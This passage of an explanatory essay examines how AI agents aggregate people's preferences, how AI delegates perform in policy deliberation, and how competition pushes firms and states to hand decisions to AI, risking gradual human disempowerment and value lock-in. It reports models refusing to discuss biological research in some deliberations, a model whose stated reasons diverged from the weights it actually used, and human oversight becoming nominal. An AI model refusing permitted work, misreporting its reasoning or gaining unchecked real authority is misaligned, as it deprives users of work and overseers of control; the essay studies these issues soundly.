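The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the agent adds a fourth option, "leave the river as it is", and every voter ranks it just below "no dam". If a first choice now earns three points, "no dam" gets 47 points, the small dam 35 and the large dam 32. "No dam" has replaced the small dam as the winner without anyone changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues warn that this matters for language models because they generate many versions of the same answer. It matters even more for an agent that draws up its own list of plans, since whoever controls the list can influence the result.

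### Honest reports and strong preferences

Voting also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 55 residents would each gain 1 unit of welfare from the dam's cheaper electricity, while 45 would each lose 10 because the reservoir would flood their homes. Under majority vote, the dam gets built, at a net loss of 395 units. Under random dictatorship, it gets built 55 percent of the time. An agent that added up everyone's gains and losses would not build it, but it would have to ask people how strongly they feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

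In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, so the average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, which is closer to what that person wanted. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way, so the first person gains nothing by exaggerating, but only because the median ignores how far the lowest rating is from the others.

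*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to design rules with these tradeoffs in view. It describes a system by its impact, ψ, which lists the system's average effect on each feature people care about, compared with choosing at random. For the agent, the features might be electricity prices and flooded land. Person n's preferences are a list of weights, θₙ, with one weight for each feature. That person's welfare is θₙ · ψ, the sum of the effects on each feature, each multiplied by its weight.

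Because welfare is a simple sum in this model, a designer can search for the system that does the most good overall while keeping the harm to any person or group below a set limit. In the dam example, such a limit could rule out the project unless the 45 residents received compensation. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship and a separate vote on each decision never reward a false report in their model. Exaggerating doesn't help under either rule, because both count only which option a person prefers. The model adds up the effects of separate decisions, so it doesn't directly handle linked ones like the tax and the spending.

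Someone still has to set the limit on harm and decide whose welfare counts. The mathematics makes those choices and their consequences visible, so the choices should be easier to debate.

### From opinions to a slate

Other researchers have extended social choice to cases where nobody has a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) collected free-text opinions from 100 people and used a language model to condense them into five statements. The model predicts how much each person would agree with a new statement and writes statements that a given group would support. A voting rule then picks a set of statements that reflects the size of each group. For example, if 20 of the 100 people share a view, at least one of them should end up with a statement they agree with. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) developed the approach further with a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate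 Engine).

This is a principled form of Overton pluralism because it gives a reason for including each view. But it produces only a slate of statements. Five statements about the dam would give an agent a fair summary of the disagreement, much as the Habermas Machine gives a group a statement it can endorse, though the agent would still have to decide what to do.

Agents will also face far more decisions than people can vote on. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarizes Tianyi Qiu's framework for this problem. Qiu starts from a sample in which each item is one person's view on one issue, and uses statistical methods from the study of machine learning to work out when a decision based on the sample will also suit the people and issues left out. But Qiu also proves impossibility results like Arrow's, so a larger sample doesn't remove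 the need to choose a rule for combining people's views.

### Whether agents follow the rule

Once people agree on a rule, the agent has to apply it reliably. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several people at once. They note that developers mostly train models to serve one user, and that chat software usually merges several people's messages into a single user's turn.

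In one test, people with different levels of authority gave the assistant instructions. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to new model development while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it. When instructions conflicted, nearly all the models became less accurate at following the valid ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94 to 87 percent. In another test, assistants had to find a meeting time that suited everyone. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80 percent of the time, and the task was harder with larger groups. Some models also became worse at keeping one user's information from another as conversations went on.

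These tests measure how well models obey a known rule. The researchers fixed the ranking of users in advance and call it "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They warn that ranking people by seniority could strengthen existing inequalities of power, and think users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes in following the chief executive's orders, but the tests don't measure whether those orders should come first.

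Residents of a region often have no common boss. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed technical standard for agents that work for different principals, lists three ways to resolve a conflict when no principal has authority over the others. The principals can agree, apply a rule they accepted beforehand, or take the conflict to an arbiter they all accept. All three depend on agreement among the principals, which the agents can't supply themselves.

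### Agents that follow an organization's policy

A bank or court can tell an agent to follow its policy, but that may not avoid these problems. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested whether models weigh evidence as an organization does or just get similar results. They used past decisions to estimate how much weight the organization gave to each fact about a case, and did the same for each model. They then compared the two sets of weights on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, 0 no relation and −1 the opposite pattern.

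The first study used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Ten models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and those that weighed the facts more like the court also predicted its decisions more accurately. Describing the court's weights in the prompt greatly improved some of the models that had initially done poorly.

The second study used German consumer credit decisions. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad risks, five models were right between 44 and 54 percent of the time, close to guessing, but DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of applicants while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent. An audit that checked only accuracy would therefore barely distinguish a lender that rejects almost everyone from one that accepts two-thirds.

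When the researchers described the bank's past policy to the models, the models gave more weight to ordinary financial facts, such as the length of the loan. They did not adopt the bank's reliance on sex, marital status, or whether the applicant was a foreign worker. That may be good, because lenders today generally shouldn't discriminate in this way. But the models did the task so poorly that the researchers can't tell whether the models resisted discrimination or failed to adopt the policy.

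Even an organization with clear authority therefore has to decide whether its policy means its past practice, its stated values or current law. People who depend on its decisions also need to know which factors the agent gives weight to. A rejected applicant who knows only the agent's accuracy can't do much to challenge the decision. The agent's own explanation may not help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57 percent of cases but gave it little weight in its decisions.

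### One delegate for each person

Designers can give each person a delegate agent that speaks, negotiates or decides for them, instead of asking one agent to serve everyone. The delegates must still reach a decision together. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes how such agents both cooperate and compete, even in a task as simple as scheduling a meeting. A delegate also has to stay loyal under pressure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a 75-item test in which the other party probes an agent for the private information of the person it represents or pushes it for concessions.

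*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale study of AI delegates in policymaking. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, first used an AI model to simulate each member of the public. A delegate interviewed each persona, and the delegates discussed a policy. After each round, another AI agent, the Policy Writer, revised a draft.

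In 1,000 early trials, the delegates wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. They agreed so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers therefore had them divide a budget among four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another. In a discussion on AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

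They started 6,000 of these deliberations and completed 5,947. In the other 53, models refused to discuss biological research. For each deliberation, they randomly varied the delegates' instructions, speaking order and underlying model. They measured a persona's influence by how closely the final budget matched the persona's preferred budget. If a persona preferred a 40–30–20–10 split and the group chose 30–30–20–20, the match was 90 percent, because a tenth of the money was allocated differently.

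Delegates gained influence for reasons that had little to do with the merits of their case:

- Those with instructions to write longer messages had more influence.
- Those with instructions to be less cooperative had more influence.
- Those that stated their preferences as numbers had more influence. Exaggerated numbers also helped, but less than honest ones.
- Those that spoke later in a round had more influence.
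- Delegates based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models, and delegates based on Mistral Large had less.

Whether a delegate argued with logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

The lack of an explicit voting rule probably explains some of this. The Policy Writer read the discussion and produced a budget, so a delegate that filled more of the discussion could pull the budget towards its persona's wishes. If the group had averaged everyone's preferred budget, writing long messages would not have helped a delegate, although exaggerating its preferences would have. Discussion can do things averaging can't, such as reveal a cost nobody had considered, but the group could have discussed the budget first and then applied a stated rule.

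### What people thought of their delegates

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans. Each took part in three versions of the budget task, in random order:

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | Discussed the budget with four AI personas | 7.6 |
| Delegate agent | Gave an interview, after which a delegate spoke for them | 6.9 |
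| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

On these ratings, delegates closed slightly more than half the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. They closed 68 percent of it on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82 percent on a fairness questionnaire. The fairness ratings for delegates and direct discussion did not differ significantly.

However, nobody in this experiment deliberated with another person. Even in the direct discussion, the other four members were AI personas. When asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, participants split 50–50, but they had no experience of the human version. Some also found it hard to keep up with the AI personas, which might have made direct discussion less attractive than it would be with neighbours. The budgets had no effect on real spending, so the study measured how people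 felt about the process and not whether it gave them power.

Most participants thought their delegates had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. So people seem to value taking part for reasons other than accurate representation. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their delegate "was steamrolled". Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system. Anthis and colleagues recommend using delegates to amplify human input rather than replace it.

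### Delegates as a remedy for disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the argument about gradual disempowerment, suggest AI delegates as one way to strengthen human influence. They hope delegates could represent people's interests "with high fidelity" while keeping up with the competition that displaces people.

The best reason to want delegates is that people have little time. If a region makes 1,000 decisions a year and each takes half an hour to understand, a resident would need 500 hours to follow them all. Most residents can't pay lobbyists to follow decisions for them, as companies can. A delegate could read every planning notice and object when a new reservoir would flood the street of the person it represents. Anthis and colleagues add that delegates could take part in technical discussions, or in confidential ones that a company or government can't open to the public.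 Even a mediocre delegate could be an improvement for someone who has never attended a council meeting.

One drawback of delegates is that people may give less attention to the issues themselves. In the Anthis experiment, people changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 points when a delegate spoke for them. The difference is small, but it came from a single short session. Over several years, a resident who leaves the dam to a delegate may not hear the arguments that would have changed their mind, and the delegate will keep defending their old opinion. Checking the delegate would take some of the time it was supposed to save.

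People may also lose political skills, because they learn to run a campaign, chair a meeting or compromise with an opponent mostly by doing it. No experiment has yet shown that using delegates erodes these skills, and representative democracy already lets most citizens leave such work to others. The greater danger is that delegates replace the few who do this work now, such as councillors and union organizers. If the delegates then failed, few people would know how to organize without them.

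The hardest problem is people's loss of leverage over governments, which follows from Kulveit and colleagues' own argument. Governments listen to people partly because they need their taxes, work and cooperation. A delegate can object as often as it likes, but it can't pressure a government by withholding labour the government no longer needs. If officials are free to ignore objections, better arguments won't force them to act. Delegates might speed up the loss of leverage, because a government that can consult a million of them overnight has less need to persuade the people they represent.

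Faster consultation also carries a risk. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural changes. If delegates immediately turned every swing in opinion into policy, a propaganda campaign could change the law before people had time to reconsider.

Designers can reduce some of these problems. They could give every delegate the same underlying model and limit how often each may speak, as Anthis and colleagues suggest with speaking budgets. They could also require delegates to interview their principals again before important decisions. But to preserve people's leverage, the law has to make institutions depend on their consent. For example, a region could let delegates do most of the reading and negotiate the size of the dam and the compensation for the villagers, but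 still forbid construction until residents approve the plan in a vote.

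## Do models that represent people's values reduce the pressure to hand decisions to AI?

Models that represent people's values probably don't reduce the pressure to hand decisions to AI, and they may increase it. The pressure comes from competition. A region that forbids a dam until residents have voted will act more slowly than a neighbour whose agents decide overnight, and knowing residents' views more accurately does little to reduce that delay. But better representation makes delegation seem safer, which removes one reason not to delegate.

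### Why rivals delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand AI systems decisions about investments and suppliers, as well as routine work, because the systems will make those decisions faster and eventually better. A firm that insists on close human oversight would then lose business to one that doesn't. AI also has a cost advantage, because a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while each human expert takes years to train. Employers of people also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, firms and students stop investing in the skills it needs, so fewer people can do it.

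The threat of falling behind can drive adoption even if nobody falls behind. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) gives each worker a payoff of y − χ · max(0, ȳ − y), where y is the worker's output, ȳ is the average output and χ is the strength of competitive pressure. Suppose AI raises output from 10 to 12, and χ is 0.5. A worker who avoids AI while everyone else uses it gets 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9 instead of 12, so adopting it raises that worker's payoff by 3, though it raises output by only 2. Once everyone has adopted AI, nobody incurs the penalty, so an observer would see no sign of the pressure.

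Choices that suit each person or firm can still leave all of them worse off. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that standards of knowledge decline this way when people rely on AI without shared norms for doing so. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model the same problem for layoffs in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings in wages but shares the resulting loss in sales with its rivals, because those workers spend less. In their illustrative case, AI costs 30 percent of a wage, and each replaced worker costs the industry 35 percent of a wage in lost sales. Two competing firms would automate 1.5 times as much as would maximize their joint profit, and a large number of firms would automate twice as much.

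Their model is about consumer demand and doesn't include control. But the loss of public control has the same structure, since a firm that delegates decisions to AI gets the benefit while everyone shares the loss.

### Two firms

Suppose two firms compete, and each chooses whether people or an AI system will make its main decisions. The table shows what a firm earns.

| The firm's choice | If its rival keeps humans deciding | If its rival delegates too |
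| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep humans deciding | 10 | 4 |
| Delegate to an ordinary AI system | 14 | 8 |
| Delegate to one that represents people's values | 15 | 9 |

With the ordinary system, a firm earns 4 more by delegating, whatever its rival does (14 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't delegate, 8 instead of 4 if it does). This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms delegate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had delegated. To prevent this, a government would have to impose a penalty of more than 4 on delegating.

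Now suppose the AI system represents the values of customers, staff and neighbours, so a firm that delegates faces fewer complaints and lawsuits. Delegating now earns a firm 5 more than not delegating, whatever its rival does. Both firms still delegate and still earn less than 10, but stopping them now takes a penalty of more than 5. A fine of 4.5 would have worked before, but a firm that delegates alone now earns 10.5 after paying it, so it still delegates.

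If better representation adds v to a delegating firm's earnings, the temptation to delegate grows to 4 + v, and the loss when both firms delegate shrinks to 2 − v. When v is more than 2, both firms earn more by delegating than they did with humans in charge, so they no longer face a dilemma, though the public still may.

Better representation could also lead firms to start delegating. Suppose a clumsy AI system would earn a firm only 9.5 if it delegated alone and 3.5 if both firms delegated. Both firms would then keep humans in charge. If better representation added 1 to each figure, making them 10.5 and 4.5, both firms would delegate.

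The extra 1 might also come entirely from winning the rival's customers. A firm that delegated alone would then earn 15, but if both firms delegated, their gains would cancel out and leave them with 8. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove a similar result for AI that produces more per task. Each firm automates more to gain market share, but the level of automation that would be best for all of them stays the same.

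### States that live on oil

States compete too, and Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to lose ground to countries that rely on AI. Governments also have domestic reasons to delegate to AI. AI administrators would be cheaper and more consistent than human ones, and they would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. A ruler may see all of these as advantages, even though officials who object can protect citizens.

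Governments would also depend less on citizens for money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government can raise by taxing labour:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxes. If ε is 1 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.9 as AI replaces workers, the maximum falls from 37.5 to about 9 percent of output. The government would have to raise most of its money elsewhere, probably from AI.

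That would make the government's position like that of an oil state, which can neglect its citizens. Irwin and colleagues claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. The Saudi case is more relevant to AI than a poor oil state. Saudi citizens have had free health care, cheap fuel and plentiful public jobs, but they do not elect a national legislature. Kulveit and colleagues call the equivalent outcome with AI relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even get richer while their influence shrinks. A government with an accurate model of its citizens' wishes could keep them content without having to obey them.

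Norway is the best counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It still pays for most public spending with ordinary taxes. This suggests that countries should decide who controls the income from AI before that income becomes large. But Norway is only a partial guide to AI, because its government still needs people to work for it.

### What people have done so far

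Most of the argument so far is forecast. The measured evidence is thinner and more mixed.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Normann, Rulié and colleagues put 300 participants into simulated markets with two competing firms each, where the cheaper firm sold to all 60 customers. A third of the participants set their own prices, a third could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game of many rounds, and a third could use the algorithm's suggestions or override them. The algorithm had learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival who undercut it.

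Between 45 and 86 percent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and the group. They adopted it more often when they could override it, but less often as they gained experience. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, partly because participants kept undercutting the algorithm's prices.

So competition doesn't always push people to delegate more. But this algorithm was no faster or cheaper than a person, and the pressure to delegate comes from those advantages. The effect of the override supports the worry about representation, because it shows that people delegate more readily when delegating feels safer.

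Other evidence counts against that worry. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built three AI advisors for each of 121 people from their answers to a questionnaire about values. One advisor recommended the decision that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. After seeing the advisors respond to eight dilemmas, participants said which, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants. They rejected all three in 12 percent of choices about which advisor to consult, but in 38 percent of choices about which to let act for them. When they did let an advisor act, they chose the fully matched one no more often than the others. People with the strongest value priorities were the least willing to let an advisor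 draft a message.

Sharing someone's values was therefore not enough to make them willing to delegate. But every advisor matched the participant in some way, so the experiment can't show whether people would have delegated even less to an advisor that didn't. The tasks were also hypothetical, and participants faced no rival.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. People wanted more automation when they trusted the agent more and expected to save money. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say. *DoubleAgents* (2025) tested a scheduling and email assistant that users corrected over time. Users' comfort with letting it plan rose from about 5 to 6.5 out of 7. Better alignment or familiarity with the assistant may have caused the increase.

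For firms, the evidence is mostly about jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. This is the company's own explanation, and it doesn't show who now makes the decisions. For public administration, the case still rests mainly on argument.

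Military planners have particular reasons to delegate decisions to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists cost, the risk that an enemy will jam the link to a remote operator, and the need to keep up with AI-driven attacks. Researchers have mostly measured attitudes and judgement rather than what armies do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public on a hypothetical task of identifying targets, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. It found some evidence that the cadets had a better sense of AI's benefits and risks than people of similar age and education, which is mildly reassuring.

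Polls suggest that competition also changes what the public wants. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that these opinions changed when people believed another country was already working on such weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?* likewise found, in a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, that learning that rivals or allies were developing autonomous weapons made people more supportive of them.

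### If delegation makes everyone better off

Suppose better representation of people's values adds 3 to the earnings of a firm that delegates. Two delegating firms then earn 11 each, more than they earned when humans made the decisions. If customers and workers gain too, it is fair to ask why anyone should mind losing control.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes simulations in which delegating to AI distributed influence more equally and satisfied minorities more often. But it also describes an experiment on risky group decisions after which most participants said they would rather play for themselves. They may have valued control, or they may have disliked the very unequal gains.

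Control also matters for welfare, because people may need it to correct mistakes. Suppose people get 10 units of benefit a year under human control and 11 if they delegate to AI. Each year, the AI-run system has a 5 percent chance of drifting away from what people want, after which it gives them only 5. If they can't change the system, the drift is permanent. Their expected annual benefit then falls below 10 in the fourth year, and their expected total over 20 years is about 173, compared with 200 under human control. If they can always repair the system after one bad year, the expected total is about 214. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how people can gain from delegation and still have good reason to insist on being able to reverse it.

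Another reply is that people's values may include keeping humans in charge, which many of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted. A model that represented those values could decline to make final decisions, or advise its operator to leave them to a person. In the two-firm example, however, a firm whose model did this would earn 4 while its rival earned 15, so it would have a strong reason to switch models. The restraint would last only if every available model behaved the same way, which would require a law or an agreement among developers.

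If people oppose AI weapons only until a rival builds them, as the polls on weapons suggest, a model that tracks public opinion accurately will show growing support as soon as the race begins. It would then reflect the pressure to hand decisions to AI rather than reduce it.

The most persuasive reply is that voters keep their legal power. A legislature can ban or tax delegation, and its laws apply to every firm in the country. Societies also have long experience of delegating power safely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that judges hold great power over the public but have to follow precedent and give reasons. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will come to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, leaving voters with formal power that matters less and less. That is a forecast, and for now legislatures can act, although their laws don't bind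 rivals abroad.

### The critique of gradual scenarios

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. The feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account always makes matters worse, and people slide towards disaster without much of a fight. Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the path:

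- People act on what they believe is happening, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.
- Those who lose from a technology organize against it, and those who gain from it organize in its defence.
- Early decisions about technical standards or rules can be hard to undo later.
- The United States, China and the European Union have different institutions, so AI will spread through them in different ways.
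- People who feel that a technology threatens their freedom often resist it.

Jedlička concludes that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause enough conflict to redirect or stop its development.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, though Kulveit and colleagues say people can still intervene. People also do resist AI. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it.

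But the examples also show that successful resistance depends on leverage. The screenwriters won because studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had less leverage, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. According to the gradual account, AI will take away the leverage strikers have had, so past successful strikes can't refute it. They do suggest that resistance has a better chance while institutions still need people.

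Differences between countries can also help or hurt. If Europe restrains AI and keeps its citizens influential, other countries can learn from its example. But if the United States and China don't follow, Europe may end up like the firm that earns 4. The polls on weapons show that beliefs can speed up a race as well as slow it down.

Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades. The critique therefore implies that the future is less predictable, but not that the competitive pressure would go away. Neither side has data to show whether resistance will be strong enough.

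### Acting on the pressure itself

A law can require that a person make certain decisions, such as refusing someone benefits or using lethal force. In the two-firm example, such a law takes away the option to delegate, and both firms earn 10. The drawback is that decisions are slower, and sometimes worse where AI has better judgement.

Such a law is also easy to obey only on paper. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If an AI system chooses the options and frames the tradeoffs, it can have real authority even though a manager signs off on the result. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure may make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful. Reliable AI makes this problem worse.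 If a system is right 99 percent of the time, an official who reviews 200 cases a day has to stay alert all day to catch about two errors. Recommendations that already reflect the official's values would be even easier to approve without thinking. A serious rule would therefore limit how many cases one person may handle and require reviewers to study the evidence before they see the recommendation.

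A tax can reduce the pressure to delegate if it falls on delegation itself. A 50 percent tax on profits halves every number in the table, so delegating is still the better choice. A basic income funded by general taxes helps people who lose their jobs but doesn't change that choice either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that in their model only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive. They set the tax at ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the total demand lost when a firm automates a task and N is the number of firms, so that each firm pays for the harm it does to the others. Nobody knows how to put a comparable price on lost public control, so setting a tax to protect it would be partly guesswork. The tax would also have to rise as better representation made delegation more attractive.

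Irwin and colleagues propose a more practical design. AI companies would pay a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text they already bill customers for. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts, and the money would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. The possible objections they discuss include that the tax could stifle innovation and that the countries that lead in AI could block it. They haven't solved the problem of firms that run models on their own machines.

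The tax has a larger gap for this purpose, though, because it would apply only to final consumption. It would exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid discouraging investment, so a firm that let AI choose its suppliers would presumably pay nothing. The tax would raise money without doing much to keep people in charge, and a government that came to depend on that money would be closer to the position of an oil state.

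The third option is an agreement among rivals. If two firms sign an enforceable contract to keep humans in charge, both earn 10. The conditional promises that saved the bus service aren't enough here, because each firm gains by breaking its promise after the other has kept it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, that a firm can't easily undo automation once it has paid for it, and that an agreement covering only some firms solves only part of the problem. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a technology. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites "Pacing the frontier", a statement issued by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, but employees can't commit their employers to an agreement.

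No court can enforce such a deal between states. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They add that the more value people give up under a restriction, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, though they think these could allow time for something better.

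Representing people's values better could help countries agree to limit AI weapons. Support for these weapons depends on what other countries do, so many people may want their country to build them only if others do, and may most prefer that nobody does. A model or survey of current support alone would miss this. If it also covered what people would want if other countries built the weapons and if they didn't, negotiators on both sides could see that their publics would accept mutual restraint. Governments would still have to inspect each other's systems and punish violations.

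## Does pluralism stop a single developer from fixing its own values in place?

Pluralism can help prevent a developer from fixing its values in place by accident, but it can't stop a developer that wants to do so, because that developer can remove the pluralism. The danger is greatest if competition ends with one company's model in most homes, schools and offices. Millions of people would then get advice that reflects that company's outlook, whether or not anyone there meant to spread it.

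### Deliberate lock-in and drift

Values are locked in only when people can hardly change them any more, or no longer realize that they could. A model's slant alone doesn't cause this, since a newspaper can take one side for a century without stopping readers from buying its rivals.

Suppose most families in a country ask the same company's assistant how to look after elderly parents, and the company's staff believe that adult children should do it at home. Lock-in is deliberate if the company's leaders decide to spread that belief and train each new model to discourage other arrangements. It can also happen through drift, without anyone deciding to spread the belief. The staff write training examples that seem sensible to them, the assistant suggests home care a little more often than it otherwise would, and fewer families consider care homes. Some care homes close, and fewer people train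 as nurses. Twenty years later, home care may be the only practical choice in many towns, so an assistant that recommends it is giving good advice.

Values can also become fixed when a model isn't updated as society changes. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that the researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI had built AI, aligned it to their own values and seen it spread as widely as today's chatbots. People today would find those values repressive, but the system would still apply them. Developers could let this happen just because new data and retraining cost too much.

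### The case for pluralism as a safeguard

A pluralistic assistant could interrupt the drift towards home care early. An Overton-pluralistic assistant would mention care homes and paid carers as well as home care, so families would keep considering those options and more care homes might stay open. A steerable assistant would help a campaigner argue for public funding of care homes, even if the company's staff disagreed. People who later wanted to change course would still know the alternatives and could get help arguing for them, without the assistant having to persuade anyone.

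Pluralism also affects whether developers can learn that people want something different. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies to each, some of which the researchers had selected to express different values. The researchers placed people's choices and the answers of 21 models on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression.

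People's choices varied widely within every country. Almost all of the models' English answers fell at the secular and self-expressive ends of the scales, a region that contained only 41 percent of people's scores. The comparison is approximate because an AI judge classified the models' answers, and it was right on 80 to 91 percent of the replies whose values the researchers already knew.

This narrowness matters because in preference training, people usually choose among replies that a model has written. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four ordinary replies included at least one that expressed traditional values. A grieving person who wants a reply that draws on their faith can't choose one if all four are secular, so the data record a preference for the best secular reply. A developer could therefore sincerely ask the public to correct its model and collect feedback that reflects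 the model's own outlook.

Zhang and colleagues found that simply asking one model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15 to 60 percent. Models trained on data from these varied replies learned differences in values much better than models trained on PRISM, whose replies came from 21 models. The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

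The strongest case for pluralism as a safeguard is that people can't correct a developer, even one that wants to be corrected, if its model never offers them the answers they would prefer. This argument depends on the developer wanting to be corrected.

### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman proposes a way to keep a model's values up to date without retraining the model. A jury of simulated people votes on the model's answers, and the operator adds new jurors as society changes. The method has three stages:

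1. Many people compare pairs of answers to a set of questions. From their choices, the system learns a small number of features that explain how people's values differ, and a weight on each feature for each person. These weights make a formula that scores any answer roughly as that person would.
2. When a user asks something, the language model drafts several different answers. A jury of these formulas ranks the drafts, a voting rule picks the winner, and the user sees only that answer.
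3. Some years later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The system keeps the features fixed and learns only the new people's weights, which is far cheaper than starting again. The new people's formulas can then serve on juries.

Suppose answers are rated on two features, care for others and respect for authority and tradition. An answer that favours looking after parents at home rates 1 on care and 2 on authority, and one that favours professional carers rates 2 and −1. A juror who weights care at 0.5 and authority at 1.2 scores home care at 0.5 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 2.9 and professional care at −0.2. A juror who weights care at 1.2 and authority at −0.4 scores them at 0.4 and 2.8, so replacing the first kind of juror with the second changes the jury's vote.

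Freedman tested the method with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and six features from research on moral psychology. Juries of 30 voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from different centuries mostly chose different answers, so new jurors changed what the system said. Freedman partly determined this result by setting the typical weights for each century by hand. A more useful finding is that the formulas the system learned from a limited number of comparisons ordered 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs correctly.

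The voting rule mattered most when a jury mixed all three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, the 16th-century juries' favourite answer won most often under two common rules, and the 20th-century juries' favourite won most often under two others. The 21st-century juries' favourite was not the most frequent winner under any of the four rules on any of the three questions. An operator could therefore get an old-fashioned answer by choosing the voting rule or keeping old jurors, and still truthfully say that a diverse jury had voted. Freedman warns that if operators make such choices without enough transparency or public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes".

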